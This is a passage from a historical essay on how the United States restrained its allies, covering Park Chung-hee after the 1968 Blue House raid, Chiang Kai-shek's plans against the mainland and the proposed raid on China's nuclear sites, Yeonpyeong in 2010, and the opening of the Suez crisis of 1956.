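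Izumikawa's own explanation of the hub-and-spokes system starts with the allies' incentives. Each ally could get far more protection from the United States than from its neighbours, so it pressed for a strong tie with Washington. The stronger that tie became, the less reason the ally had to form ties with the others. In this account, the system was an unintended result of many separate bargains.

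This evidence weakens Cha's account of why the treaties took the form they did much more than it weakens the claim that the United States used them for restraint. Eisenhower told Rhee in writing that the treaty depended on his not restarting the war. But Rhee had demanded the treaty, and American officials first offered it to get him to accept a truce. They seem to have discovered much of its value as a restraint while bargaining over it.

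### The raid on the Blue House

Park, a former general, faced a much more immediate provocation than Rhee had. On 21 January 1968 a team of 31 North Korean commandos got within 300 yards of the Blue House, the presidential residence in Seoul. South Korean intelligence had expected a raid that month. Kang In-deok, who then ran its North Korea bureau, recalls in Ostermann and Person (2011), *Crisis and Confrontation on the Korean Peninsula 1968-1969*, that troops positioned their lines assuming the commandos would march at four kilometres an hour. The commandos marched at ten, and had already passed each line by the time it formed.

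On 23 January North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*, and its crew. Washington now had hostages to recover, and it told its ambassador, William Porter, to advise Seoul in the strongest terms against retaliating for the raid. Park summoned Porter the next day and complained that the Americans seemed more worried about South Korean reprisals than about getting satisfaction from the North. Porter's *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State* (1968) records Park's promise that he would not undertake unilateral reprisals "at this point". Porter thought this was what Washington needed, but added that "if there is another incident all bets are off".

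The strike Park wanted would have been preventive as well as retaliatory. He told Porter that North Korea had another 2,400 men with similar training in six centres, and that he would like to eliminate them all in one blow before they came south.

It is less clear that Park could have carried out a strike. Kang remembers the air force chief saying that he had no plans for bombing the North and that his F-5 fighters were not capable of it. Kang, who briefed Park in person, did not sense that he was considering an attack. But Cyrus Vance, the American envoy who arrived three weeks later, told President Lyndon Johnson that Park had wanted to react violently and that Porter had prevented it. Kang was speaking forty years later, and Vance had reason to stress the danger he had been sent to reduce. Both may be right, since Park could have been angry enough to want a strike that his air force was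 unable to carry out.

### The Vance mission

South Korea's foreign minister had asked for a special envoy as a sign of American commitment. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the mission explains that the department and Porter were reluctant at first, but relations deteriorated while the Americans pursued diplomacy over the two incidents. Seoul particularly resented that the Americans were holding private talks with North Korea about the *Pueblo* without it. Johnson sent Vance, a former deputy defence secretary, who was in Seoul from 11 to 15 February.

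Vance's instructions were firm but offered Park equal treatment. According to *Memorandum Prepared by the Department of State* (1968), Vance was to tell Park that neither government should take reprisals without first fully consulting the other. He was also to have Park reaffirm the authority of General Charles Bonesteel, who commanded both the American troops in Korea and the UN Command. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1968), Johnson's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told Vance that he could be "very tough indeed" in describing how Congress and the American public might react to a rash move.

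Park wanted an American pledge to join in instant retaliation if the North mounted another such raid. His ministers proposed a secret minute committing the United States to an automatic response, and claimed that Dulles had given the Philippines a similar promise in 1958. *Memorandum From Cyrus R. Vance to President Johnson* reports that Vance refused all of this, along with any change to the defence treaty. An automatic pledge would have let a North Korean raid bring the United States into a war without Washington choosing to fight. It would also have given South Korean hawks a way to start a war by provoking a raid. Vance suspected that some of the North's raids were already responses to raids from the South.

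The refusal did not ease Park's fear of another attack, so Vance relied on aid to address it. Johnson had asked Congress for an extra $100 million in military assistance that year. Park wanted far more, and his list, which included six squadrons of F-4 fighter-bombers and four new airfields, would have cost about $1.5 billion. Vance declined to endorse the list and argued for equipment to catch infiltrators. He also recommended raising the regular military aid programme from $160 million to $200 or $210 million a year.

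The type of equipment mattered as much as the amount of money. Better border defences met Park's need for safety, whereas F-4s would have given his air force the means to strike the North, which it lacked. When Vance reported to the White House, Rusk remarked that Washington had faced the same problem in deciding how much to give Rhee. Vance still thought that Park would have to receive some F-4s because the South Korean public expected them, so the aid offered in place of an attack included some of the means to carry one out.

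*Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach) to President Johnson* (Katzenbach, 1968) reports that in March the Americans also arranged to train and equip Park's bodyguards, an inexpensive response to his fear for himself and his family. They also used Park's anger to argue for restraining the North, telling Moscow how hard it was to hold back the South Koreans while the provocations continued and asking the Russians to use their influence in Pyongyang.

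Vance secured a joint communiqué that committed Park to consult the United States whenever he thought South Korea was under threat. Vance and the foreign minister's staff spent ten hours on it in one meeting, and Park resisted issuing it until the last morning of the visit. Vance judged that the commitment somewhat reduced Park's freedom of action.

Park then said that if the North attacked the Blue House again, or some equally important target, he would consult Washington first but would not guarantee to follow its advice. In the State Department's *Notes of the President's Meeting With Cyrus R. Vance*, Vance called such consultations "only formalities". Rhee had promised much the same in 1953. A promise to consult is still useful because it gives the patron warning and perhaps a few hours to use other levers.

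### How credible was the threat to leave?

Bonesteel had meanwhile called in the South Korean joint chiefs and told them that if their country acted alone, he would have to recommend withdrawing American troops. Vance reported that the chiefs took this "very calmly".

A similar threat over Vietnam had more visible effect. South Korea had two divisions fighting there beside the Americans, and Prime Minister Chung Il-kwon suggested to Vance that the National Assembly might force him to bring them home. Vance answered that the United States would then withdraw its own troops from Korea. According to Porter's (1968) *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State*, Chung "gasped, sputtered" and fetched Park's principal secretary. Park later assured Vance that the divisions would stay.

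The Vietnam threat was easier to believe because Washington would have had a practical reason to carry it out. Rusk had pointed out that only an American division from Korea could replace a Korean one in Vietnam. A South Korean reprisal would have created the opposite situation, because American soldiers held a key part of the border across two likely invasion routes, American aircraft sat wing to wing on six South Korean airfields, and about 12,000 American civilians lived mostly around Seoul. Vance thought a war would be extremely likely to involve American troops immediately.

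Bowie wrote in 1953 that Rhee had to believe the United States was determined and able to stay out of a war he started. By 1968 the United States could not stay out. Its troops in South Korea reassured Park and deterred the North, but they also made it hard for Washington to claim that he would fight alone. Bonesteel could threaten to recommend withdrawing them if Park retaliated against the North, but war might have started before anyone could act on the recommendation.

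Johnson also wanted Park to send another South Korean division to Vietnam, and agreed only "most reluctantly" to leave the request out of Vance's instructions. A patron that needs something from its ally has to be careful about how hard it pushes.

### Generals who would delay an order

Vance found allies inside the South Korean government. Chung and Park's principal secretary, Yi Hu-rak, urged him to tell Park plainly that attacking the North would wreck the economy and endanger American support. They evidently thought Park would take the warning more seriously from an American.

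The senior officers were even more useful. Vance told Johnson that the generals would tell the Americans about an order to attack and would "drag their feet". Park was drinking heavily and issued all sorts of orders at night. His generals waited until morning and ignored any order he did not mention again. Bonesteel learned of this from the officers, who respected his position as UN commander. Operational control thus gave South Korean officers a regular and legitimate reason to talk to an American general about their orders, a benefit that no agreement listed.

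But one general told Bonesteel that although unilateral action terrified him, the officers would have to obey if the order came. Clark Clifford, about to become defence secretary, called this "a weak reed". Delay works against an impulsive order, but it would have done little if Park had repeated the order sober the next day.

### The raids that operational control did not stop

South Korea was already attacking the North on a small scale. Vance reported about two raids a month across the demilitarised zone, and counted eleven between 26 October and December 1967. In November a twelve-man team apparently blew up a North Korean divisional headquarters and returned without casualties. The defence minister personally controlled the raiding units, and most of the cabinet first heard about the raids from Vance.

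American officials in Korea had known something about this for over a year. In Ostermann and Person's volume, the historian Park Tae-gyun writes that American ambassadors and Bonesteel repeatedly warned the prime minister, and even the president, in 1966 and 1967. He also writes that North Korean soldiers killed six Americans and one South Korean in November 1966, while Johnson was visiting Seoul. The UN Command investigated and concluded that the North had killed them in retaliation for an unauthorised South Korean raid about a week earlier.

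The raiders needed almost nothing that Bonesteel controlled. Twelve men can leave on foot without the fuel, ammunition and orders that a division needs. Those pass through many people, so an American commander would probably notice a division preparing to move. Operational control was therefore a much better restraint on an invasion than on a raid, even though a raid could have started the same war.

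Washington could have pressed the matter harder. At the White House meeting, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the American joint chiefs, said that the United States could not prove the South's raids had taken place. Johnson answered, "I would just as soon not prove it." His government was publicly accusing the North of some 570 incursions, and Rusk feared embarrassment if the South's raids became known. Vance expected the South to carry out another raid by March.

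Park did not retaliate for the Blue House raid. In November 1968 North Korean guerrillas landed on the east coast around Ulchin and Samcheok, and again South Korea launched no attack that led to war. Park had reserved the right to act if the North struck the Blue House a second time. The landing was serious but did not meet that condition, so his threat was never fully tested.

### Did restraint push Park towards secret and independent weapons?

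A restrained ally may try to escape its patron's control. In April 1968, two months after Vance left, the South Korean air force formed Unit 684 on the island of Silmido and trained 31 recruits to kill Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader. The government never sent them. In August 1971 the surviving recruits killed most of their guards and hijacked a bus into Seoul, where most of the group died.

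Revenge seems a simpler motive for the unit than American pressure, since the unit mirrored the Blue House raid down to the number of men. The timing also fits the idea that Park prepared secret retaliation because he was denied open retaliation, but South Korea had been raiding the North since at least 1966 and hardly needed American pressure to think of covert action. That pressure may have made secrecy more attractive, though the records of the Vance mission predate the unit and cannot settle the question.

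A few years later, Park sought military independence. He founded an agency to develop weapons at home in 1970, and by the mid-1970s he was pursuing a nuclear weapon and trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressed France and South Korea until Park gave up the purchase in 1976. Most accounts begin with President Nixon, who announced in 1969 that Asian allies should do more for their own defence and then withdrew one of the two American divisions in Korea. Park Tae-gyun places the turning point in relations earlier, in the crisis of 1967–68, but Yoon Ha-jung, who worked on American affairs in the South Korean foreign ministry at the time, recalls no significant tension.

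Nixon's withdrawal is the stronger explanation for the nuclear programme, because it actually removed protection. But in 1968 Park had already heard Vance and Bonesteel speak of removing American troops. Threatening to withdraw reminds an ally that protection can end, and an actual withdrawal soon afterwards would have made that harder to forget.

### Yeonpyeong, 2010

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), the American commander held full operational control of South Korean forces until 1994, when Seoul took back peacetime control. The American commander would still take over in a war. Many South Koreans find even this demeaning, partly because the system began as a way to restrain them. The two governments agreed in November 2025 to speed up the transfer of wartime control, but the *ROK US Policy Brief* (2026) from IPUS, a Seoul National University institute, reported that two of the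 three certification stages were still pending.

Seoul was therefore free to decide how to respond when North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the disputed sea border, on 23 November 2010. The attack involved about 170 shells and killed four people. South Korean marines fired back during the attack. Hwang recounts that the government then prepared a massive retaliation, but that strong American objections persuaded it to moderate its response. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, wrote in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that the original plans involved aircraft as well as artillery. He, President Barack Obama and other senior officials telephoned their South Korean counterparts repeatedly over several days, and South Korea kept to artillery fire.

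Persuasion worked even though the United States did not have peacetime command of South Korean forces and its ally was much richer and better armed than under Park. The case looks somewhat unusual against Hwang's statistics, which show major powers restraining weaker allies in this way only during the Cold War. The result had the same limit as in 1968, since within two weeks the incoming defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, promised to answer another such attack with air strikes.

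## Taiwan: blocking Chiang Kai-shek's plans against the mainland, 1953 to 1965

Chiang Kai-shek accepted a written rule that he needed American agreement before attacking, whereas Rhee had promised Washington only that he would give notice. Chiang then spent more than ten years asking for that agreement. His Nationalist government had lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, about 100 miles from the mainland. It also held small islands within artillery range of the coast, chiefly Quemoy and Matsu, which Chiang saw as a way to return. American officials did not want to fight China for him, but they did not want his government to collapse either, so they neither fully approved nor flatly refused many of his requests. In 1963 his government asked for help with a preventive raid on the sites where China was building its first atomic bomb.

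### From a promise to consult to a duty to agree

When the Korean War began in June 1950, President Harry Truman sent the American Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to stop Communist China and Chiang's Nationalists from attacking each other. On 2 February 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower ended the fleet's orders to stop Chiang from attacking the mainland, announcing that the navy would no longer "shield Communist China". Newspapers called this the unleashing of Chiang.

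Washington soon had second thoughts, as Henry recounts in *Unleashing and Releashing Chiang Kai-shek, 1953–1954* (2022). The United States was supplying Taiwan with F-84 jets, and State Department officials feared that Chiang might use them for "some adventures" that would widen the war. In April Dulles told the National Security Council that he needed a quick commitment from Chiang not to use the aircraft recklessly.

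Taiwan's foreign minister, George Yeh, promised not to start operations that might harm American interests, and asked how his government could tell which operations those were. Washington answered that Taipei should consult it before doing anything that would "radically alter the pattern or tempo" of current operations, and specifically before any offensive use of aircraft. The State Department's *January–November 1953* summarises the result as a commitment to consult before "any major offensive operations", which left Taipei free to continue small raids.

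Chiang was also watching how Washington treated Rhee. In June 1953 Dulles warned him that if Rhee's defiance forced the Americans out of Korea, Washington would have to reconsider its policy on Taiwan too. The American ambassador reported that Chiang understood this as a "thinly veiled threat". Chiang was hurt, because he had been urging Rhee to compromise. Henry argues that Taipei learned from the Korean case that Washington would not sign an alliance treaty with a state in an unfinished civil war unless it could control the risk of being dragged in.

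The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan on 2 December 1954, three months after China began shelling Quemoy. The consent clause was in notes that Dulles and Yeh exchanged on 10 December (State Department, 1954). *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China* (Dulles, 1954) gives the text the negotiators had agreed in November.

The note's central sentence made the use of force from Taiwan, or from any other territory Chiang held, "a matter of joint agreement". The treaty promised to defend only Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. Without the reference to other territory, Chiang could have attacked from Quemoy and then relied on American protection if China struck back at Taiwan. The note also covered land he might later control, so it would still have bound him if his troops had taken territory on the mainland.

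The note exempted emergency action that was "clearly an exercise of the inherent right of self-defense", so a garrison under bombardment could return fire without asking Washington first. The word "clearly" made it harder for Taipei to present a planned offensive as defence.

A final sentence barred Chiang from moving forces that the two countries had built up together out of Taiwan and the Pescadores if this would substantially weaken the defence of those territories. Dulles told Eisenhower, in a memorandum in the State Department files, that Taipei would need American agreement to transfer equipment to the offshore islands. If Chiang had been free to station his best troops on the offshore islands, an attack there could have threatened Taiwan's survival, and Washington might have had to fight for places it had never promised to defend. Dulles believed the whole arrangement would leave the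 Nationalists unable to "involve us in a war with Communist China".

The note was easier for Chiang to accept because its wording applied to both governments, although only Chiang's wanted to invade the mainland. Both governments kept the commitment private at first, but Eisenhower sent the notes to the Senate with the treaty in January 1955.

When Yeh asked whether the notes covered his navy's interception of ships, Dulles left the question open, replying that the circumstances varied too much for a blanket agreement, according to McConaughy's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1954). The limit on troop movements did not work as intended. By 1958 Chiang had stationed about a third of his ground forces on the offshore islands. When China shelled Quemoy again that August, Eisenhower faced the entanglement that the note was meant to prevent.

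Dulles flew to Taipei in October 1958 and obtained a joint communiqué. In it, Chiang's government declared that its principal means of recovering the mainland would be the political principles of Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese republic, "and not the use of force". Taipei soon explained that it could still use force if people on the mainland rose up, which gave Chiang a reason to look for signs of an uprising.

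### Small drops and postponed answers in 1962

The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people on the mainland between 1959 and 1961. Chiang thought the survivors might rebel if his troops led the way. By early 1962 he wanted to parachute in teams of 200 men with American air support.

In *Draft Message From President Kennedy to the Assistant Secretary of State*, Kennedy (1962) gave Averell Harriman, who ran Far Eastern affairs at the State Department, arguments to use with Chiang. Harriman was to repeat that the 1954 notes governed any return to the mainland. He could cite the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba a year earlier to show what happened when governments acted on bad intelligence and hope. Washington had approved drops of 20 men largely because Americans were not involved. Supporting drops of 200 would be a major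 change of policy and would need "compelling evidence".

Chiang had already rejected smaller drops once. In mid-1961, Taipei was planning to drop 200 to 300 men, and American officials suggested teams of 20 instead. Kennedy approved a plan for six such teams that July. When everything was ready a few months later, Taipei declined to send them because it considered them too small to be useful.

Kennedy's next offer, on 31 March 1962, looked more generous. The State Department's *Memorandum to the Chief of the Central Intelligence Agency Station in Taipei* (1962) contains the instructions to Ray Cline, the station chief. Cline could keep in touch with Taiwanese planning for a single drop of up to 200 men. The United States would meanwhile prepare two C-123 transport aircraft and train Taiwanese crews to fly them. This work would be done in the United States and take about six months. Taiwan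 would receive the aircraft only once both governments agreed that an operation was "feasible and timely".

Kennedy edited the draft by hand. He added a sentence saying that Washington was preparing the capability but had "made no decision at this time to proceed". He wanted Taipei to take responsibility for any such drop. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told Cline to use the paper as talking points but not to give it to anyone in Taipei.

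The offer gave Chiang visible progress but left every important decision with Washington. It also gave him a reason not to act alone for at least six months, because doing so would probably have lost him the aircraft.

China noticed the talk of invasion and by June was reinforcing its army in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. American officials could not tell whether it was preparing to defend the coast or to attack the offshore islands. On 22 June, according to Harriman's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over a drink at his house that the United States had no intention, "under existing circumstances", of encouraging or supporting an attack on the mainland. He added that Chiang had agreed to take no offensive action without full consultation and prior American consent.

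Apart from its effect on Chiang, the consent clause was useful because Harriman could cite it to an adversary as a reason not to expect an invasion. He also warned that Washington could not stand by if China took aggressive action. Dobrynin, apparently surprised, asked whether the Americans would really help defend the offshore islands, and Harriman answered, "why not?" Bismarck had given Russia a similar mixture of reassurance and warning.

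Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations, but their ambassadors in Warsaw met occasionally. Harriman told Dobrynin that John Cabot, the American ambassador there, would give the Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, the same information the next day. Wang later recalled that Cabot's assurance had considerable influence in Beijing. Kennedy then said publicly on 27 June that the United States opposed the use of force in the area.

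Chiang still wanted landing ships and bombers. Alan Kirk, a retired admiral and the new ambassador in Taipei, was inclined to refuse them frankly. Harriman (1962), in *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, told him on 8 August that the answer "should not take form of final turn-down". Kirk was to say that Washington was unwilling to provide the equipment under present circumstances but would reconsider if they changed. Harriman added that only two C-123s should go to Taiwan, because a larger number might raise Chiang's hopes of the 200-man drops and might alarm China if it noticed them.

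Harriman wrote of the smaller drops that the United States had no urgent need to test conditions on the mainland, except for "anticipating, containing and diverting" pressure for larger operations. Two weeks later Kennedy approved another 20-man drop.

Harriman also thought military planning could help persuade Chiang. Kirk could encourage Chiang's staff to study whether their forces, as then equipped, could land in support of a widespread uprising. The study might lead to more requests for equipment, but it might also show Chiang how hard a landing would be. Kirk had to avoid any appearance of joint planning. Harriman opposed a similar study of a landing in response to an attack on the offshore islands, because he did not want Taipei to consider such a response acceptable.

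Chiang had reportedly talked of resigning and leading a revolutionary movement. Harriman saw this as an implied threat that Chiang, once out of office, might claim he was no longer bound by his government's promise while still controlling what it did. Harriman doubted that Chiang meant it, but the threat points to a weakness of any consent clause, which binds a government more securely than it binds the people who dominate it.

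Chiang did not invade, though American delay was only one of the reasons. He lacked the ships to carry and supply a large force, China had reinforced the coast, and the worst of the famine was over. Delay worked well against this plan because Chiang was counting on hunger to produce a rebellion, and his chances fell as the harvests recovered. But delay also meant that he never heard a final refusal, so he kept asking.

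### The proposal to raid China's nuclear sites

Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang's son and the head of his security services, visited Washington from 6 to 13 September 1963. According to a note in the State Department's *Draft Minutes* (1963), he told Cline that his father would not invade for the next 18 months unless the mainland rebelled. In return he wanted American support for many more secret operations on the mainland. But The Harvard Crimson's *Official JFK Papers Released* describes a memorandum that Chiang Kai-shek sent to Kennedy that same month, setting out his intention to invade.

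According to the minutes, the younger Chiang argued to Bundy on 10 September that Communist China was weaker than at any time since 1949, that the Soviet Union would not come to its aid, and that new factors could soon change both conditions. He proposed sea raids and parachute drops, growing from small teams to large ones in three stages six months apart.

He then said that Taiwan had located missile sites and atomic installations on the mainland and wanted to work with the United States on ways to remove them. His government would take full political responsibility and asked only for "transportation and technical assistance". The United States had an interest in the offer because a raid by Taiwanese commandos might destroy the sites without an openly American attack.

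Bundy answered that Washington gave high priority to weakening the Communist government, "particularly its nuclear growth", and would examine any proposal carefully. His main objection was that China and the Soviet Union were drifting apart, and a major attack with heavy American involvement could drive them back together. He said the moment for major action without a danger of Soviet intervention had not come and might never come. Bundy wrote "when major" into the draft of that sentence, which left smaller operations open. But he noted that Taiwan's small operations had achieved little in the last two or three years, and he questioned whether larger ones would do better.

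Kennedy asked more practical questions the next day, according to the record quoted in Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), a study of American policy on the Chinese bomb. He wanted to know whether aircraft could really carry 300 to 500 men as far as the atomic installation at Baotou, in northern China, and whether the Chinese would shoot them down. Chiang replied that CIA officials had told him the day before that the operation was feasible. Kennedy again brought up the Bay of Pigs and asked for better intelligence.

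Before Chiang left, he and John McCone, the director of the CIA, agreed to set up a joint group to study attacks on the nuclear sites. Any operation would need approval from the top of both governments. Burr and Richelson found no details of what the group did. The CIA's *Notes for Mr. McCone* (1963) reports that Chiang went home understanding that the United States would not support an abrupt military move to recover the mainland. That understanding concerned an invasion, not the raid on the nuclear sites, which was still under study.

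### A patron that was tempted too

Kennedy had been considering force against China's nuclear programme before Chiang's visit. In January 1963 Bundy told McCone that the president considered a nuclear-armed China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. In April the American joint chiefs listed ways to coerce China into accepting a nuclear test ban, ranging from sabotage by Taiwanese troops to air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, nevertheless called overt force "unrealistic". In July Kennedy had Harriman find out in Moscow whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested.

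Burr and Richelson show that planning continued anyway. In mid-December 1963 the joint chiefs completed a plan for conventional air strikes. It would have required so many sorties that they suggested also studying a nuclear attack. The Pentagon and the CIA also examined sabotage by Taiwanese teams. That autumn a Taiwanese U-2 spy plane, under American direction, tried and failed to photograph Baotou in infrared to learn whether the suspected reactor there was running. The Americans treated a running reactor as off limits because attacking it could have spread radioactive material.

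A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, made the strongest case against attacking China's nuclear programme. In a study completed in April 1964, he concluded that Taiwan's air force could not carry out the strike alone and that Washington could not convincingly hide any help it gave. A 100-man sabotage team could badly damage a site but not destroy it completely, and stopping the programme might require several teams to strike distant sites at almost the same time. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground.

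Johnson thought a covert raid was the most politically feasible option, provided the United States could dissociate itself from it. But China might retaliate against Taiwan, and Washington would then have to choose between defending an ally that had struck first and abandoning it. Chiang Ching-kuo's promise to take full political responsibility did not remove that problem.

American intelligence was also wrong about Baotou, the most discussed target. Analysts thought it held a reactor making plutonium for China's first bomb, but it was a fuel plant, and the bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, hundreds of miles away. A raid on Baotou might have slowed the supply of materials, but it would have left the Lanzhou plant intact. Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January 1964, four months after Kennedy and Chiang discussed the raid.

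Johnson also doubted that the threat was serious enough to justify such risks. He expected China to behave cautiously with a small nuclear force, since the United States could strike Chinese territory and China could not strike back in kind. Bundy still leaned towards preventive action and thought a summary of this analysis played down the political effects of a Chinese bomb.

On 15 September 1964 Bundy, McCone and the secretaries of state and defence recommended letting the Chinese nuclear test go ahead rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and President Lyndon Johnson agreed. They still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, told Bundy that he took a Chinese bomb more or less for granted. The presidential election was also weeks away, and Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace.

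Taiwan could not reach the sites in force without American transport, so Washington could stop a raid by withholding it. It was less certain that Washington would keep doing so. American officials had been interested in the raid partly because Taiwanese soldiers would carry it out. They dropped the idea because they came to doubt that any attack would work or be worthwhile, and Taiwan's promises had little to do with their decision.

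### Reassurance after the Chinese test

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Cline, by now a senior CIA official in Washington, flew to Taipei a week later to calm Taiwan's leaders. His report is in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). The foreign minister told him that people feared three small bombs could destroy the island's main cities, and that American retaliation afterwards would be small consolation. Chiang Kai-shek said, "we are the target", and thought European allies would keep the United States from using nuclear weapons on Taiwan's behalf. He remained "unconsoled" by American explanations.

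*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) adds that Chiang challenged the United States to give him the means to destroy China's nuclear installations. Washington gave him further assurances instead. The American embassy called Cline's briefing highly successful, which is hard to reconcile with Chiang's words.

Chiang's complaint shows why reassurance may not stop an ally from attacking preventively. A promise to retaliate can deter a rival from using a new weapon, but an ally that does not expect to survive the first strike may still want to destroy the weapon beforehand. Taiwan later started its own nuclear weapons programme, much as Park did in South Korea, and the United States eventually forced it to stop.

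### The losses at sea in 1965

Chiang had been preparing an invasion all this time. In April 1961 he set up a secret staff to plan it under the name Project National Glory. By 1965 the staff had detailed plans for landings on the Fujian coast. In August 1965 two Taiwanese warships carried special forces on a reconnaissance mission towards Dongshan island. Chinese torpedo boats and gunboats sank both, and Taiwan lost about 200 men killed or captured. In November the Chinese navy sank another Taiwanese ship near the island of Wuqiu.

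Between these two defeats, Chiang Ching-kuo, now defence minister, returned to Washington with a plan to seize five provinces in south-western China. He presented it partly as a way to help the Americans in Vietnam. Johnson was determined to keep the Vietnam War from becoming a war with China, and his administration turned the plan down early in 1966. Chiang Kai-shek's planners kept working for several more years, though their staff shrank and they were less hopeful of success.

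The sea battles probably did more than any American argument to discredit an invasion, because Taiwan had lost warships on small missions and could hardly expect to protect slow convoys of landing craft. But Washington had denied Chiang the ships and bombers he wanted in the years when he thought the mainland was weakest. Taiwan could mount the August mission with ships it already had, which made it similar to the South Korean raids of 1967.

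### How other allies judged the restraint of Chiang

American officials often worried that restraining Chiang would frighten their other allies. Dulles predicted in September 1954 that a retreat from the offshore islands would have disastrous effects in Korea, Japan and the Philippines. Iain Henry's *What Allies Want* (2020) tests this fear against American and Australian archives from the 1954–55 crisis.

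Henry argues that allies want a patron to be reliable, which he defines as sharing their view of which interests matter and how to pursue them. On this view, a patron that is too loyal to a reckless partner can seem just as unreliable as one that abandons a partner. Many strategists assume instead that allies want a patron to stand by all its partners, because disloyalty to one suggests disloyalty to the rest.

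As Henry's theory predicts, Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Japan feared a war over the islands more than a retreat from them. In January 1955 Eisenhower planned to guarantee Quemoy publicly while Chiang evacuated the Tachen Islands, further north. The British objected, and Washington reduced the guarantee to a private one that it might disavow if it leaked. The American ambassador in Tokyo thought the Japanese would probably greet the news "with relief" if the islands fell because the United States stood aside, although Dulles had been citing Japan as a reason to stand firm.

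That April, Eisenhower decided not to defend Quemoy and Matsu and asked Chiang to withdraw from them. In return, he offered to station a Marine division on Taiwan and blockade part of the Chinese coast. Chiang refused, telling the American envoys that "soldiers must choose proper places to die". The crisis eased only because the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, offered talks. The allies had helped to restrain Washington, but the American offer had not persuaded Chiang to leave the islands.

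South Korea and the Philippines wanted the United States to stand firm. Henry attributes South Korea's view largely to Rhee's hope that a wider war would let him attack the North. The Philippine government feared Washington might abandon it next. However, the American embassy thought most Filipinos overestimated the offshore islands' importance and assumed any fighting would stay local. Henry acknowledges that both reactions fit the idea that disloyalty damages a patron's reputation, and that a single crisis cannot establish a general rule.

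## Britain, France and the United States at Suez: restraint that failed before the attack and worked after it

Unlike Chiang Kai-shek, who needed American ships and aircraft to invade the mainland, Britain and France had their own. In the autumn of 1956 they joined Israel in attacking Egypt, after the United States had spent three months urging them not to. Washington then got a ceasefire within about a week and a promise of withdrawal four weeks later, mostly by declining to lend Britain money or help it find oil. Pressman's definition of restraint covers ending a policy as well as preventing one, so Suez counts as a failure followed by a success.

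### Warnings without a threat

Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, nationalised the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956, a week after Washington withdrew its offer to help pay for his dam at Aswan. Much of western Europe's oil came through the canal. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, wanted to take the canal back and bring Nasser down. France blamed Nasser for supporting the rebels in Algeria, and Israel feared the weapons Egypt was buying from the Soviet bloc. In Texas National Security Review's *What to Make of the Suez Canal Crisis*, reviewers of a recent history of the crisis stress that French determination strongly influenced British policy. Washington therefore faced several hawkish allies encouraging one another.

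Eden was open about his intentions at first. On 27 August 1956 he told Eisenhower that Britain and France were continuing their military preparations (*Message from Anthony Eden to Dwight D. Eisenhower on the Suez Crisis*). Eisenhower's reply of 2 September, *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*, opposed the use of force "at this juncture". He wrote that the American public flatly rejected force and that he doubted Congress would authorise even minor support. He predicted that an attack would unite the peoples of the Near East, North Africa and much of the rest of Asia and Africa against the West for a generation or longer.

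Eisenhower had made the letter firmer than Dulles's draft. He struck out a sentence conceding that Eden had a reason to keep preparing for war. But he also agreed that Nasser deserved a setback, and he did not threaten Britain with any consequences if it attacked.

In a second letter six days later, Eisenhower offered Eden an alternative to force. He proposed weakening Nasser slowly through economic pressure and Arab rivalries, while a new pipeline and more Venezuelan oil reduced Europe's dependence on the canal, according to the passage reproduced in History Learning's *Dwight Eisenhower and Suez*. He added that force might eventually be unavoidable. In a covering note held in the State Department files, he told Dulles that the letter's only use might be to destroy Eden's "apparent fixation" that delay could bring catastrophe.

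Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, shared that fear. On 6 September he told the cabinet that a run on the pound would be better than the "slow strangulation" that would follow if Nasser gained control over the Arab oil producers, according to his official biographer (Horne 1996, *But he didn't plan it so as to replace Eden*). Eisenhower's substitute would take time, and Eden and Macmillan thought delay would help Nasser.

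American diplomacy at least postponed the attack. In a broadcast after it began, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Sinai-Suez Campaign*, Eisenhower said some allies had wanted to use force immediately in July, but "our wish prevailed" through months of negotiation. The delay was also partly due to the British armed forces, which needed weeks to assemble an invasion fleet.

### A secret plan and a silence that London misread

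As early as 3 August, Macmillan had suggested encouraging Israel to attack Egypt. Eden was shocked, according to one of his biographers, but by October he had accepted much the same idea. British, French and Israeli representatives met secretly at Sèvres, outside Paris, from 22 to 24 October and agreed that Israel would invade Sinai. Britain and France would then order both sides away from the canal and intervene on the pretext of separating them.

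Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French aircraft began bombing Egypt two days later. Eisenhower said in his broadcast, quoted in Time's *Eisenhower's Declaration of Independence on Foreign Policy*, that the United States had been neither consulted nor informed in advance. American officials had seen Israel mobilising but thought it might be about to attack Jordan. Because the three countries hid their plan, Washington lost the few days in which it could have made a specific threat against it.

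The British government also misjudged what the United States would do. Macmillan was in the United States in late September for the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. He asked George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, about help for the pound. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, reports that Humphrey promised nothing but that Macmillan went home confident of American support.

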